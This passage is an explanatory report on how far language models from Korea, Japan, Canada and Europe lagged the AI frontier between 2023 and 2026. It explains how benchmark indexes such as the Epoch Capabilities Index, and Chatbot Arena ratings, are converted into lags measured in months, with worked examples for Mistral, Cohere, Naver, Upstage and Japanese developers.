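# How far language models from Korea, Japan, Canada and Europe trail the frontier, 2023 to 2026

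## The developers, the frontier and the idea of a lag in months

In March 2023 the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, at the time the most capable language model in the world. American companies have held the lead ever since, and Chinese companies have followed some months behind. Models from developers in Korea, Japan, Canada and Europe score below the best American and Chinese ones on most general tests. Researchers and journalists often express such a gap in months, counting back from a model's release to when the world's best model did about as well. Few studies have measured this lag directly for these developers, so most of the evidence on whether it has grown or shrunk since 2023 comes from public test scores.

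### Models and tests

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which enables it to answer questions, write computer code or summarise a document. Training stores what the model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, which it can switch off.

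A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models.

Developers and outside testers compare models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as a few hundred graduate-level science questions, with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one benchmark or on an index that combines several. Two indexes matter most for this subject. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale that Epoch AI fits statistically to many benchmarks, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of scores on chosen benchmarks and runs from 0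 to 100.

### The middle powers and their developers

"Middle power" has no agreed list of members. In *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Brookings applies the term to Europe, Japan, South Korea and others, and argues that none of them can match the United States or China across the whole chain from chips to applications. It cites an estimate that American private investment in AI reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, and Korean government figures of 59 notable models that year from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Here the term means Korea, Japan, Canada and the countries of Europe, which have their own AI developers but lack American or Chinese scale. Israel and the United Arab Emirates would also fit this description but are outside the comparison.

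Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in France, which makes open-weight models for coding, reasoning, images and autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. Aleph Alpha, in Germany, trained its own large models until mid-2024, when, according to The Logic, it switched to software that clients use to build chatbots and other applications. In Canada, the Toronto company Cohere makes the Command models, which run inside a customer's own systems. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reported a merger agreement between the two companies on 16 September 2026, subject to regulatory approval. Cohere describes a combined business with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

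Korea has more developers in contention. LG AI Research, the LG industrial group's laboratory, makes the EXAONE models. Upstage, a start-up, makes the Solar models, and SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, makes the A.X models. Naver runs Korea's leading search engine and tunes its HyperCLOVA X models for the Korean market. Motif Technologies, the least known of the five abroad, is a start-up that grew out of the AI software company Moreh.

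The Japanese group is the most mixed. Preferred Networks, a machine-learning company, makes PLaMo and sells specialised versions to banks, hospitals and manufacturers. LLM-jp is a research collaboration around the National Institute of Informatics that publishes its models openly. Rakuten, the online retailer, offers models tuned for Japanese speakers. SoftBank develops its Sarashina models through a subsidiary, and NTT, the former telephone monopoly, makes tsuzumi, a comparatively small model. Sakana AI, started by former Google researchers, is an odd case because its Fugu Ultra system uses models from American laboratories.

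This report assigns each model to the country where its developer is based. Epoch AI does much the same in its database, which records the country of the organisation behind each model. This rule leaves some cases ambiguous. In the data behind its comparison of the United States and China, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models as both American and British, but the data behind its later comparison of open and closed models list them as American only. A developer's location also does not show whether it trained the model from scratch. A model is home-grown in the stricter sense if a developer in the country trained its main weights itself. The report examines disputed cases, including Sakana's, later.

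### The frontier and the lag

The frontier on a given date is the highest score that any publicly released model has reached by then. Epoch AI found that every frontier model on the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States.

The public frontier excludes models that companies are using internally before release and models that they share only with a small group of partners. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company launched for selected institutions on 7 April 2026, although its own staff had had access to a version since 24 February. The gap between released models may therefore understate the gap between the best models that laboratories have. However, outsiders can seldom test unreleased models, so only the public frontier has a usable record.

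A follower's lag is the number of months since the frontier reached the level of the follower's current best model. If a French model reaches a score today that the best American model reached ten months ago, the lag is ten months. This backward-looking measure uses existing scores. A forward-looking measure estimates how many months the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and requires assumptions about the follower's future progress.

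The two figures can differ greatly for the same pair of rivals. In July 2026 scaling01 placed the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, level with the American frontier of 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. In the same analysis, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch. Unless otherwise stated, "lag" means the backward-looking figure. The lag behind China is the same measure with the best Chinese model in place of the frontier.

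### Why months and not points

A gap in scores is simpler to calculate than a lag in months but harder to interpret, because a point has no fixed size. On a test marked from 0 to 100, a model that moves from 90 to 95 has halved its errors, while one that moves from 40 to 45 has removed only a twelfth of them. The ECI has no upper limit, so five points there mean something different again. When Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 ECI points in early 2026, it added that this was about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a comparison without which few readers could have interpreted the figure.

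Measuring the lag in months puts results from different tests on a common scale. For any test, the lag is the time between the frontier first passing a certain score and the follower doing so. *How far behind are open models?* applies this method to 17 benchmarks of various abilities, some with published questions and some without, and plots all the results on one chart.

A lag in months shows how long ago the frontier reached the level that the follower has now matched, but not how much the frontier has improved since then. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lag corresponds to 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one. If the frontier speeds up, a country's models can fall further behind in ability even while their lag in months stays the same.

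### Why the lag depends on the date

A chart can show the lag, with time running from left to right and test scores running upwards. The frontier is a staircase that steps up on the day of each record-setting release and stays flat in between. The follower has a staircase too, lower and further to the right. The lag on a particular day is the length of a horizontal line drawn left from the follower's staircase on that day until it meets the frontier's staircase.

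While the follower releases nothing, its lag grows by one month every month, because the lag runs from the date the frontier reached the follower's current level to the present. When the follower releases a better model, the lag shortens, because the frontier reached that higher level more recently. Plotted over several years, the lag looks like the edge of a saw, with long slopes up and sudden drops.

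Suppose the frontier first reached a score of 40 in January 2024 and a follower matched it in September. The follower's lag on release day was eight months. By January 2025 it had released nothing new, and the lag had grown to twelve months. If it then released a model equal to the frontier of June 2024, the lag fell to seven months. From one release day to the next, the lag shrank by one month, from eight to seven. Comparing seven with the twelve months reached just before the release would make the gain look like five months.

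Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged the frontier by an average of seven months on the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. It had kept growing since GPT-4's release in March 2023 because no Chinese model had reached that level.

A new frontier model does not change the lag of a follower that is already behind. It widens the score gap immediately, but the date when the frontier passed the follower's current level stays the same. The new model affects the lag later, when the follower reaches that model's level and the lag is measured from its release.

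The timing of releases affects the lag more for the middle powers than for China, where several strong laboratories publish new models every few months. A country that relies on one developer can go a long time between improvements, so its lag will swing widely even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the one before. Any lag given for Canada or France therefore needs a date, and a fair comparison of two periods uses either the lags on release days or averages over time.

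### Why governments count the months

Many people in these countries use American models, so a domestic lag may seem a matter of prestige until access is interrupted, as it was in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics had gained access to Mythos only that month before losing it.

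The interruption was short. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reported that the US government lifted the controls on 30 June, that the Commerce Department could still reimpose them, and that some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. In Britain, IPPR's *Locked in* treats the loss of critical AI systems as a realistic possibility.

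Governments have responded with programmes for what they call "sovereign AI", which Fortune (2026) describes as local companies building their own powerful models, with local infrastructure and control over data. How well such a model could replace foreign ones depends on its lag. If a country whose best model trails by twelve months lost access to foreign models, its users would have roughly what the frontier offered a year earlier. That might be adequate for summarising documents, but it would put a security agency in a poor position against attackers who use current models. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told Nam that it would be extremely difficult for Korea's national project to replace the leading global models, and saw the project's value in building up the domestic industry.

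Instead of relying on American models or building its own, a government can use a foreign open-weight model. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model at home. The lag behind China therefore matters as well as the lag behind the frontier, because it shows how much capability a government gives up by choosing a domestic model over a Chinese one it could download. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. It argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on that premium and on the speed of progress at the frontier. It treats building a sovereign model as only one option, along with adopting AI faster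 and controlling some part of the supply chain that the United States needs.

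## How a benchmark score is turned into months

To calculate a lag in months, a researcher needs a scale that covers models from different years and a rule for converting scores on it into dates. A single benchmark rarely works for enough years. Early models all score near 0% on a hard test and later models all score near 100% on an easy one, and at either extreme the test cannot separate a strong model from a weaker one. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Index both address this problem by combining many tests, but in different ways.

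### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one numerical scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Epoch AI wrote the paper with researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded it, and the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. The method relies on item response theory, a statistical technique developed for educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

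Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation. For any model and any benchmark:

expected score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and more capable models should score higher. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability around the 50% mark.

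Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

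Under the equation, each additional ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by a constant factor, which depends on the benchmark's slope. Ten points multiply the odds by about eight on ARC-AGI and by a little over two on WeirdML, wherever the model starts on the scale. The scale is linear in this sense, but a model's score on any one test does not rise by the same amount with each point.

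Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores in its collection. The fit uses only those scores and makes no assumption about how capability relates to a model's release date, its developer or the computing power behind it. Epoch AI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so that one odd result on a noisy benchmark has little effect on a model's estimated capability. Each model gets a central score and a 90% interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the statistical model is right.

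Models can be compared even if they have not taken the same tests. Suppose a French and an American model have no benchmark in common, but several Chinese models have taken the tests of both. The Chinese results show how much harder one set of tests is than the other, which makes the French and American scores comparable. Epoch AI likens capability to a chess player's Elo rating, which also allows comparisons between players who have never played each other. The method needs enough overlap between the tests that models have taken. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range carry little information.

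The equation alone does not fix the scale, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing two scores at 130 and 150. If it had chosen 100 and 200 instead, every score gap would be five times as large, but the order and dates of the models would be the same. This is another reason to prefer months to points.

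A single number per model is a strong simplification. On its page for the index, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field. It also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so the index may understate how far they trail too.

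Missing scores are a more basic problem for comparing middle powers. The ECI scores that Epoch AI published with an analysis of data from 1 September 2026 include 11 Mistral models but none from a Korean, Japanese or Canadian developer, so the lag for those three countries cannot be calculated from the ECI.

### The Artificial Analysis Index

The Artificial Analysis Index is simpler. Artificial Analysis runs each model on a chosen set of tests, multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

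index = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The weights add up to 100%, so the index runs from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations in four categories worth 25% each. They range from multi-week office projects to research-level physics:

| Category | Evaluations and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
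| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The European model Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Its total of 26.0 is the average of these four scores, allowing for rounding.

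One of the nine evaluations, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage, based on AI judges' comparisons of two models' work at a time. To convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, then raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. The reference model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, has a rating of 1,000 and therefore gets 0.25. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so later entrants do not change how much the rating adds to the model's index score.

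People choose how much each benchmark counts in this index, whereas the fit determines this in the ECI, so the two can give different lags for the same model. The index also has a fixed range, so a model that scores 90 has little room left to improve. Progress near the top therefore looks slower than it is, and a straight trend line would eventually run past 100, so scaling01 fits a sigmoid to the history of the index instead. When scaling01 used the index to predict ECI scores, undoing the compression at both ends of the range reduced the average error by 37%.

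Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index are not comparable. When version 4.0 replaced some of the tests with harder ones, the best model scored 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Even the small update to version 4.1.1 in August 2026 raised scores slightly, because the grading had become more reliable (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Comparing a follower's score on one version with the frontier's record on another would make the difference between the tests look like a lag.

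Applying one version of the index to every model avoids that problem but makes the scores of early models unreliable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied version 4.1 to models of all dates to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The tests in that version are so hard for models from 2023 and early 2024 that they all score near the bottom, and their order there is largely noise. On those scores, Upstage's Solar Mini, a Korean model, appeared to be the best open-weight model when it came out in early 2024, ahead of larger, stronger models. yaroslavvb removed it by hand, and without that correction an estimate of Korea's lag in early 2024 based on this index would have been badly wrong.

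### Four ways to count the months

The last step is to turn a score into a date. In the formulas below, S is the score of the follower's best model on day d, and F is the score of the best frontier model on any given day.

Epoch AI's daily rule looks back for the last day on which the frontier was no better than the follower. Scores within one point of each other count as equal:

lag = d − (last day on which F ≤ S + 1)

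yaroslavvb uses nearly the same rule without the one-point tolerance, counting back to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the follower. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model of June 2026, matched GPT-5.4 from March of that year, which gives a lag of 3.4 months.

The bracket starts from the fact that a follower's score nearly always falls between those of two successive frontier models. It gives a range:

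shorter end = d − release date of the next frontier model above S

longer end = d − release date of the next frontier model below S

The shorter end of the range is the lag under Epoch AI's rule with no tolerance. The longer end allows for the possibility that the leading laboratory reached the follower's level some time before it released a model that good. Interpolating gives a single number, but assumes that the frontier climbed steadily from the lower model to the upper one. scaling01 did this for Kimi K3, whose estimated ECI of 155.5 lay between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Those two releases give scaling01's range of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the interpolated lag was 5.3 months because Kimi K3 scored so close to the lower model. Epoch AI later put Kimi K3 at 157.3, which is still between the same two models, so the range is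 unchanged but the interpolated lag falls to about 4.9 months.

A trend line replaces the staircase of releases with a straight line through the record-setting models. If the line stands at T on day d and rises by r points a year:

lag in months = 12 × (T − S) / r

scaling01 prefers the straight line because the result does not jump when a laboratory releases a model a few weeks early or late. It gave a lag of 6.1 months for Kimi K3, more than either end of the bracket. The drawback, which scaling01 also points out, is that a straight line hides any sudden change in the pace of progress.

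The forward-looking lag needs a trend line for the follower as well. If the follower's line stands at G on day d and rises by q points a year:

forward-looking lag in months = 12 × (F − G) / q

The forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower improves. If the follower improves more slowly than the frontier, this lag will usually be the longer of the two, and if the follower does not improve at all, it will never reach the frontier model's level. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. It counts its 11-month lag from the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026. When it published the forecast in July, the remaining wait was less than eight months.

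Once enough time has passed, real scores can replace the forecast. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the best Chinese model trailed the frontier by 3.9 months on the daily rule on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3. Kimi K2 Thinking was the first Chinese model to come within a point of o3, on 6 November 2025, so catching up took 6.7 months rather than 3.9.

### Chinese models, the original case

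Epoch AI designed the daily rule to compare China with the United States. For each country, it listed the models that had the country's highest ECI at release. It dropped the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because its data begin in January 2023 and those two were probably not at the true frontier. It then applied the rule to every day for which both countries had a value. This produced the average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

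The lag peaked at 14 months largely because GPT-4 led the index for so long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024 with a score only a third of a point higher in the September 2026 data. Near that level, a tiny difference in a follower's score can therefore change its lag by most of a year. In 2025 and 2026, when a new record came every month or two, the same difference would usually have changed the lag by much less.

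The published minimum of four months suggests that the rule is ambiguous. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, with an ECI of 139.3 in the data behind Epoch AI's comparison. The leading American model had been o1-mini, at 136.4, until o1 replaced it on 17 December 2024 with 142.3. The American frontier therefore passed R1's score about a month before R1's release, which gives a lag well below the published minimum. Counting from the release of o1-mini, the last American leader that R1 had matched, gives 4.3 months, much closer to the published figure. Epoch AI may therefore have counted from the release of the matched model, which would correspond to the longer end of the bracket. The European lags below follow the written rule and count from the day the frontier passed the follower.

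Past lags can also change when Epoch AI refits the index. In the data to December 2025, no Chinese model had matched o3, and Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.7 points short of it. In the September 2026 data, the gap between these two models is 0.95 points, just within the tolerance. For 6 November 2025, the daily rule gives a Chinese lag of 6.7 months with the older scores and 4.9 months with the newer ones.

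### Mistral Medium 3, step by step

Epoch AI has not published a comparable series for Europe, so the following figures are this report's calculations from Epoch AI's scores. Days are converted to months at 30.44 days per month.

Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 on 7 May 2025. Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 134.88 in the data to December 2025, with a 90% interval from 124.93 to 136.49. With the one-point tolerance, the American frontier passed Mistral's level when it first exceeded 135.88. This happened on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.25 and was within the tolerance, and o1-mini, which scored 136.44 and was above it. Mistral Medium 3 came out 237 days later, a lag of 7.8 months.

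The September 2026 data give the same result. Epoch AI now puts Mistral Medium 3 at 135.33 and o1-mini at 136.64. The tolerance extends to 136.33, which o1-mini exceeds by only 0.31 points. If o1-mini had scored a third of a point lower, it would have counted as Mistral's equal. The search would then have moved on to o1, dated 17 December 2024, and the lag would have been 4.6 months.

The lag depends heavily on Mistral's own score. At the upper end of the older interval, 136.49, o1-mini does count as an equal and the lag is 4.6 months. At the lower end, 124.93, Mistral Medium 3 is level with GPT-4, and the frontier did not move past it until Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, which gives a lag of 14.2 months. Without the tolerance, GPT-4 would already have been ahead at that lower score, and the lag would have been almost 26 months.

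Epoch AI's newer interval for the same model is much narrower, from 131.97 to 136.52. Its lower end is now above GPT-4's score and falls between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and o1-mini, so the rule again gives 7.8 months. No American model scored in that gap before 12 September 2024, so a score can change by several points within it without changing the lag.

Mistral Medium 3's lag is 10.5 months measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 20 June 2024, and 7.8 months measured from o1-mini. Its score is four-fifths of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to o1-mini's, so the interpolated lag is 8.3 months.

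The main difficulty with a trend line is deciding where it should begin. On the day Mistral Medium 3 came out, Epoch AI's line for the frontier since the first reasoning models stood at about 146.5, 11.2 points above Mistral's score. At 14 points a year, that gap is a lag of 9.5 months. However, the line starts at 137.3 in September 2024, so it reaches Mistral's score only if it is extended back to a time before any reasoning model was on sale. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the frontier's acceleration in April 2024. A straight line through the 16 record-setting models from April 2024 to June 2026 rises by nearly 16 points a year and reaches Mistral's score in early September 2024, which gives a lag of 7.8 months.

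| Method | Low end of interval | Central score | High end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rule, December 2025 data | 14.2 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Daily rule, September 2026 data | 7.8 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Bracket, interpolated | 9.7 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Trend line from September 2024 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Trend line from April 2024 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 6.9 |

*Lag of Mistral Medium 3 at release, in months. The last three rows use the September 2026 data.*

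The central estimates agree fairly well, at about eight to nine and a half months. The full spread, from under five to over 14 months, is large enough to matter, although its upper end depends on an interval that Epoch AI has since narrowed. The spread also omits the uncertainty in the American scores, even though o1-mini's interval, 133.0 to 138.0, is about as wide as Mistral's. A complete estimate would draw all the scores jointly many times and recalculate the lag each time, because errors in tests that both models took may partly cancel out.

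Epoch AI also fits a trend line to models without reasoning, and that line reached 135.33 in mid-February 2025. Mistral Medium 3 was less than three months behind it. This gap measures how far Mistral trailed the best models without reasoning, but by then those models were no longer the frontier.

A change of two or three months in Europe's lag between one release and the next may mean nothing if it is based on a single model and a single rule. A change of a year would be hard to attribute to the choice of model or rule, at least with the narrower intervals.

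### From points to months and back

If the frontier moves at a steady rate, converting a score gap to a lag takes one division:

months = 12 × points / (points gained by the frontier per year)

A 7-point gap equals a lag of 14 months when the frontier gains 6 points a year, its average before reasoning models, and 6 months when the frontier gains 14 points a year. If a country's best model had stayed 7 points behind as the frontier's rate rose from 6 to 14, the country's lag would have fallen by more than half. For the lag to stay at 14 months, the gap would have had to grow to just over 16 points.

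This conversion only approximates the lag measured from actual releases. The 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 corresponded to an average lag of four months, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. Part of the difference arises because the frontier score rises in steps, and each new record immediately widens the score gap but not the lag. When these steps are large and frequent, the score gap makes trailing models look further behind than the lag does.

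The value of a point also changes when the index is refitted. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier at three months, or about 7 points, which it described as roughly the distance between o3 and GPT-5. In the September 2026 data, those two models are only 2.9 points apart, although their release dates, 16 April and 7 August 2025, have not changed.

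## March 2023 to August 2024: European and Canadian models close to GPT-4

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and led the ECI for 352 days, according to Epoch AI, so the frontier hardly moved for most of this period. Canada's Cohere matched GPT-4 in users' votes after 12.7 months. On the ECI, the first Chinese model came within a point of GPT-4 after 14 or 15 months, depending on the version of the data, and Mistral passed it after 16.4 months. No Korean or Japanese model of the period has a score at GPT-4's level.

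### Mistral's climb

Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Its first model, the open-weight Mistral 7B, had seven billion parameters and scored 111.8 on the ECI, six points above the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and about two below the 70-billion-parameter version. Another European developer's model, Stable Beluga 2, scored higher, at 116.8. Stability AI in London had released it in July, but had made it by tuning the largest Llama 2.

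Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, was a "mixture of experts" model. Each of its layers contained eight parallel sub-networks, and the model sent each fragment of text through only two of them. It therefore used about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time, which reduced the computation needed to run it. Mixtral scored 118.0 on the ECI, almost the same as the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI had released the previous month.

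Mistral Large followed in February 2024, without public weights. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) called it the second-ranked model generally available to developers, after GPT-4. Its successor, Mistral Large 2, had 123 billion parameters, and Mistral published the weights for research use. The programmer Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, called the model "GPT-4 class" and the second such open-weight model in two days, after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

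The table applies the daily rule to Epoch AI's scores of September 2026. The lags are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points behind frontier | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | 111.8 | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | 118.0 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | 121.0 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17 April 2024 | 121.2 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
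| Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 127.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The first two lags are calculated using scores from before 2023, which the standard index leaves out. These scores come from an earlier analysis in which Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and gave GPT-3.5, dated March 2022, a score of 118.6. Mistral 7B was clearly below that level. Mixtral scored 118.2 in the same analysis, which counts as equal to GPT-3.5 because the difference is less than one point. Without this one-point tolerance, Mixtral's lag would be 20.9 months instead of 8.9. Epoch AI advises caution with such early scores.

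From Mixtral to Mistral Large, the score gap shrank by three points, but the lag grew by two and a half months. Both models scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so both lags run from GPT-4's release date, and Mistral Large came out later than Mixtral. The lag of Europe's best model kept growing until July 2024, when the release of Mistral Large 2 cut it from more than 16 months to 2.4 months.

That low figure is sensitive to the method and to uncertainty in the model's score. Without the tolerance, it becomes 3.5 months, because GPT-4 Turbo had slightly exceeded Mistral Large 2's score in April. Trend lines fitted to the frontier give lags from 4.6 months to almost eight, depending on where the line begins and ends. The 90% interval for Mistral Large 2's score is 122.6 to 129.2. A score at the top of that range would put the model level with the frontier, with no lag, while one at the bottom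 would put it below GPT-4 and 16.4 months behind. Mistral's lag averaged about 11 months over all the days from Mixtral's release to the end of August 2024, and this average describes the period better than the lag at its last release.

### Canada and the Chatbot Arena

Cohere released Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, on 4 April 2024. It has no ECI score, and the main evidence of its quality came from the Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in May 2023 under the name LMSYS. Visitors type any request, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. They learn which models wrote the answers only after voting.

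LMSYS turned the votes into ratings on the scale that chess uses. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that a voter will prefer one model to the other:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings mean an even chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points means A should win 64% of the time. At first LMSYS adjusted the two ratings after each vote, and adjusted them more when the result was surprising. The final ratings therefore depended on the order of the votes, which makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline, but not for a model that stays the same. In December 2023 LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes together to find the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. As with the ECI, two models can be compared without having been paired, provided that both have been paired with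 enough of the same opponents.

Ratings on this scale can make large differences in ability look small, because a voter often cannot tell which of two good answers is better. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 and DeepSeek's 1,424, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By the formula above, a voter would prefer DeepSeek's answer about 39% of the time.

Within a week of its release, and after about 13,000 votes, Cohere's Command R+ ranked sixth on the Arena, level with the original GPT-4 and ahead of Mistral Large. The Arena's frontier had moved past GPT-4 in November 2023, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo, so Canada's lag on this measure was about five months.

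Command R+ probably would not have done as well on the ECI. Visitors mostly asked everyday questions, and many preferred long, neatly formatted answers, so a model could please them without matching GPT-4 at mathematics or science. In August 2024 LMSYS added a version of the ranking that corrected for length and formatting, and the order of several leading models changed. Five months is therefore a fair estimate of the gap in conversation, but probably too short for general ability.

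### Korea and Japan without a common score

Naver introduced HyperCLOVA X, Korea's most prominent model of the period, in August 2023. No general index includes both it and GPT-4, but in early 2024 GPT-4 scored 60% and HyperCLOVA X 53% on KMMLU, a Korean exam with questions from 45 subjects. Almost a year after GPT-4's release, a model designed for Korean still trailed it on a Korean test. One test in one language cannot show how many months Naver trailed in general ability, but the result makes it unlikely that Naver had reached GPT-4's level.

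Upstage's Solar 10.7B, released in December 2023, did better in the rankings. Upstage started from the weights of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. It made two copies, cut the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, joined them into a 48-layer model and trained it further. The tuned version averaged 74.2 over the six tests of a popular leaderboard for open-weight models, against 72.6 for Mixtral. But it scored 66% to Mixtral's 71% on MMLU, the broadest of the six, and owed its lead to the other tests, especially one about common misconceptions. These results are weak evidence that Korea had caught up with France, and Upstage had started with a French model. LG's EXAONE 3.0, released in August 2024, was also small, with 7.8 billion parameters.

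Japanese developers used far less computation than OpenAI. Preferred Networks released PLaMo-13B in September 2023, and LLM-jp released its first 13-billion-parameter model in October. PLaMo-13B was trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and LLM-jp's model on about 0.3 trillion. Epoch AI often estimates a model's training computation by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens and then by six. By that method, PLaMo-13B took roughly 1.2 × 10^23 operations and LLM-jp's model 2.3 × 10^22. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, about 180 times the figure for PLaMo-13B and 900 times the figure for LLM-jp's model.

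Neither model has an ECI score. Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model from September 2023, allows a rough comparison because it has as many parameters as PLaMo-13B and used somewhat more computation. It scored 102.6, nearly 24 points below GPT-4, and the Japanese models would probably have scored about the same or lower. The main Japanese releases of early 2024, NTT's tsuzumi and a Rakuten model that also started from Mistral 7B, had only about seven billion parameters each. The Artificial Analysis Index is too noisy for models this early to be useful for either country.

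### Mistral and the Chinese developers

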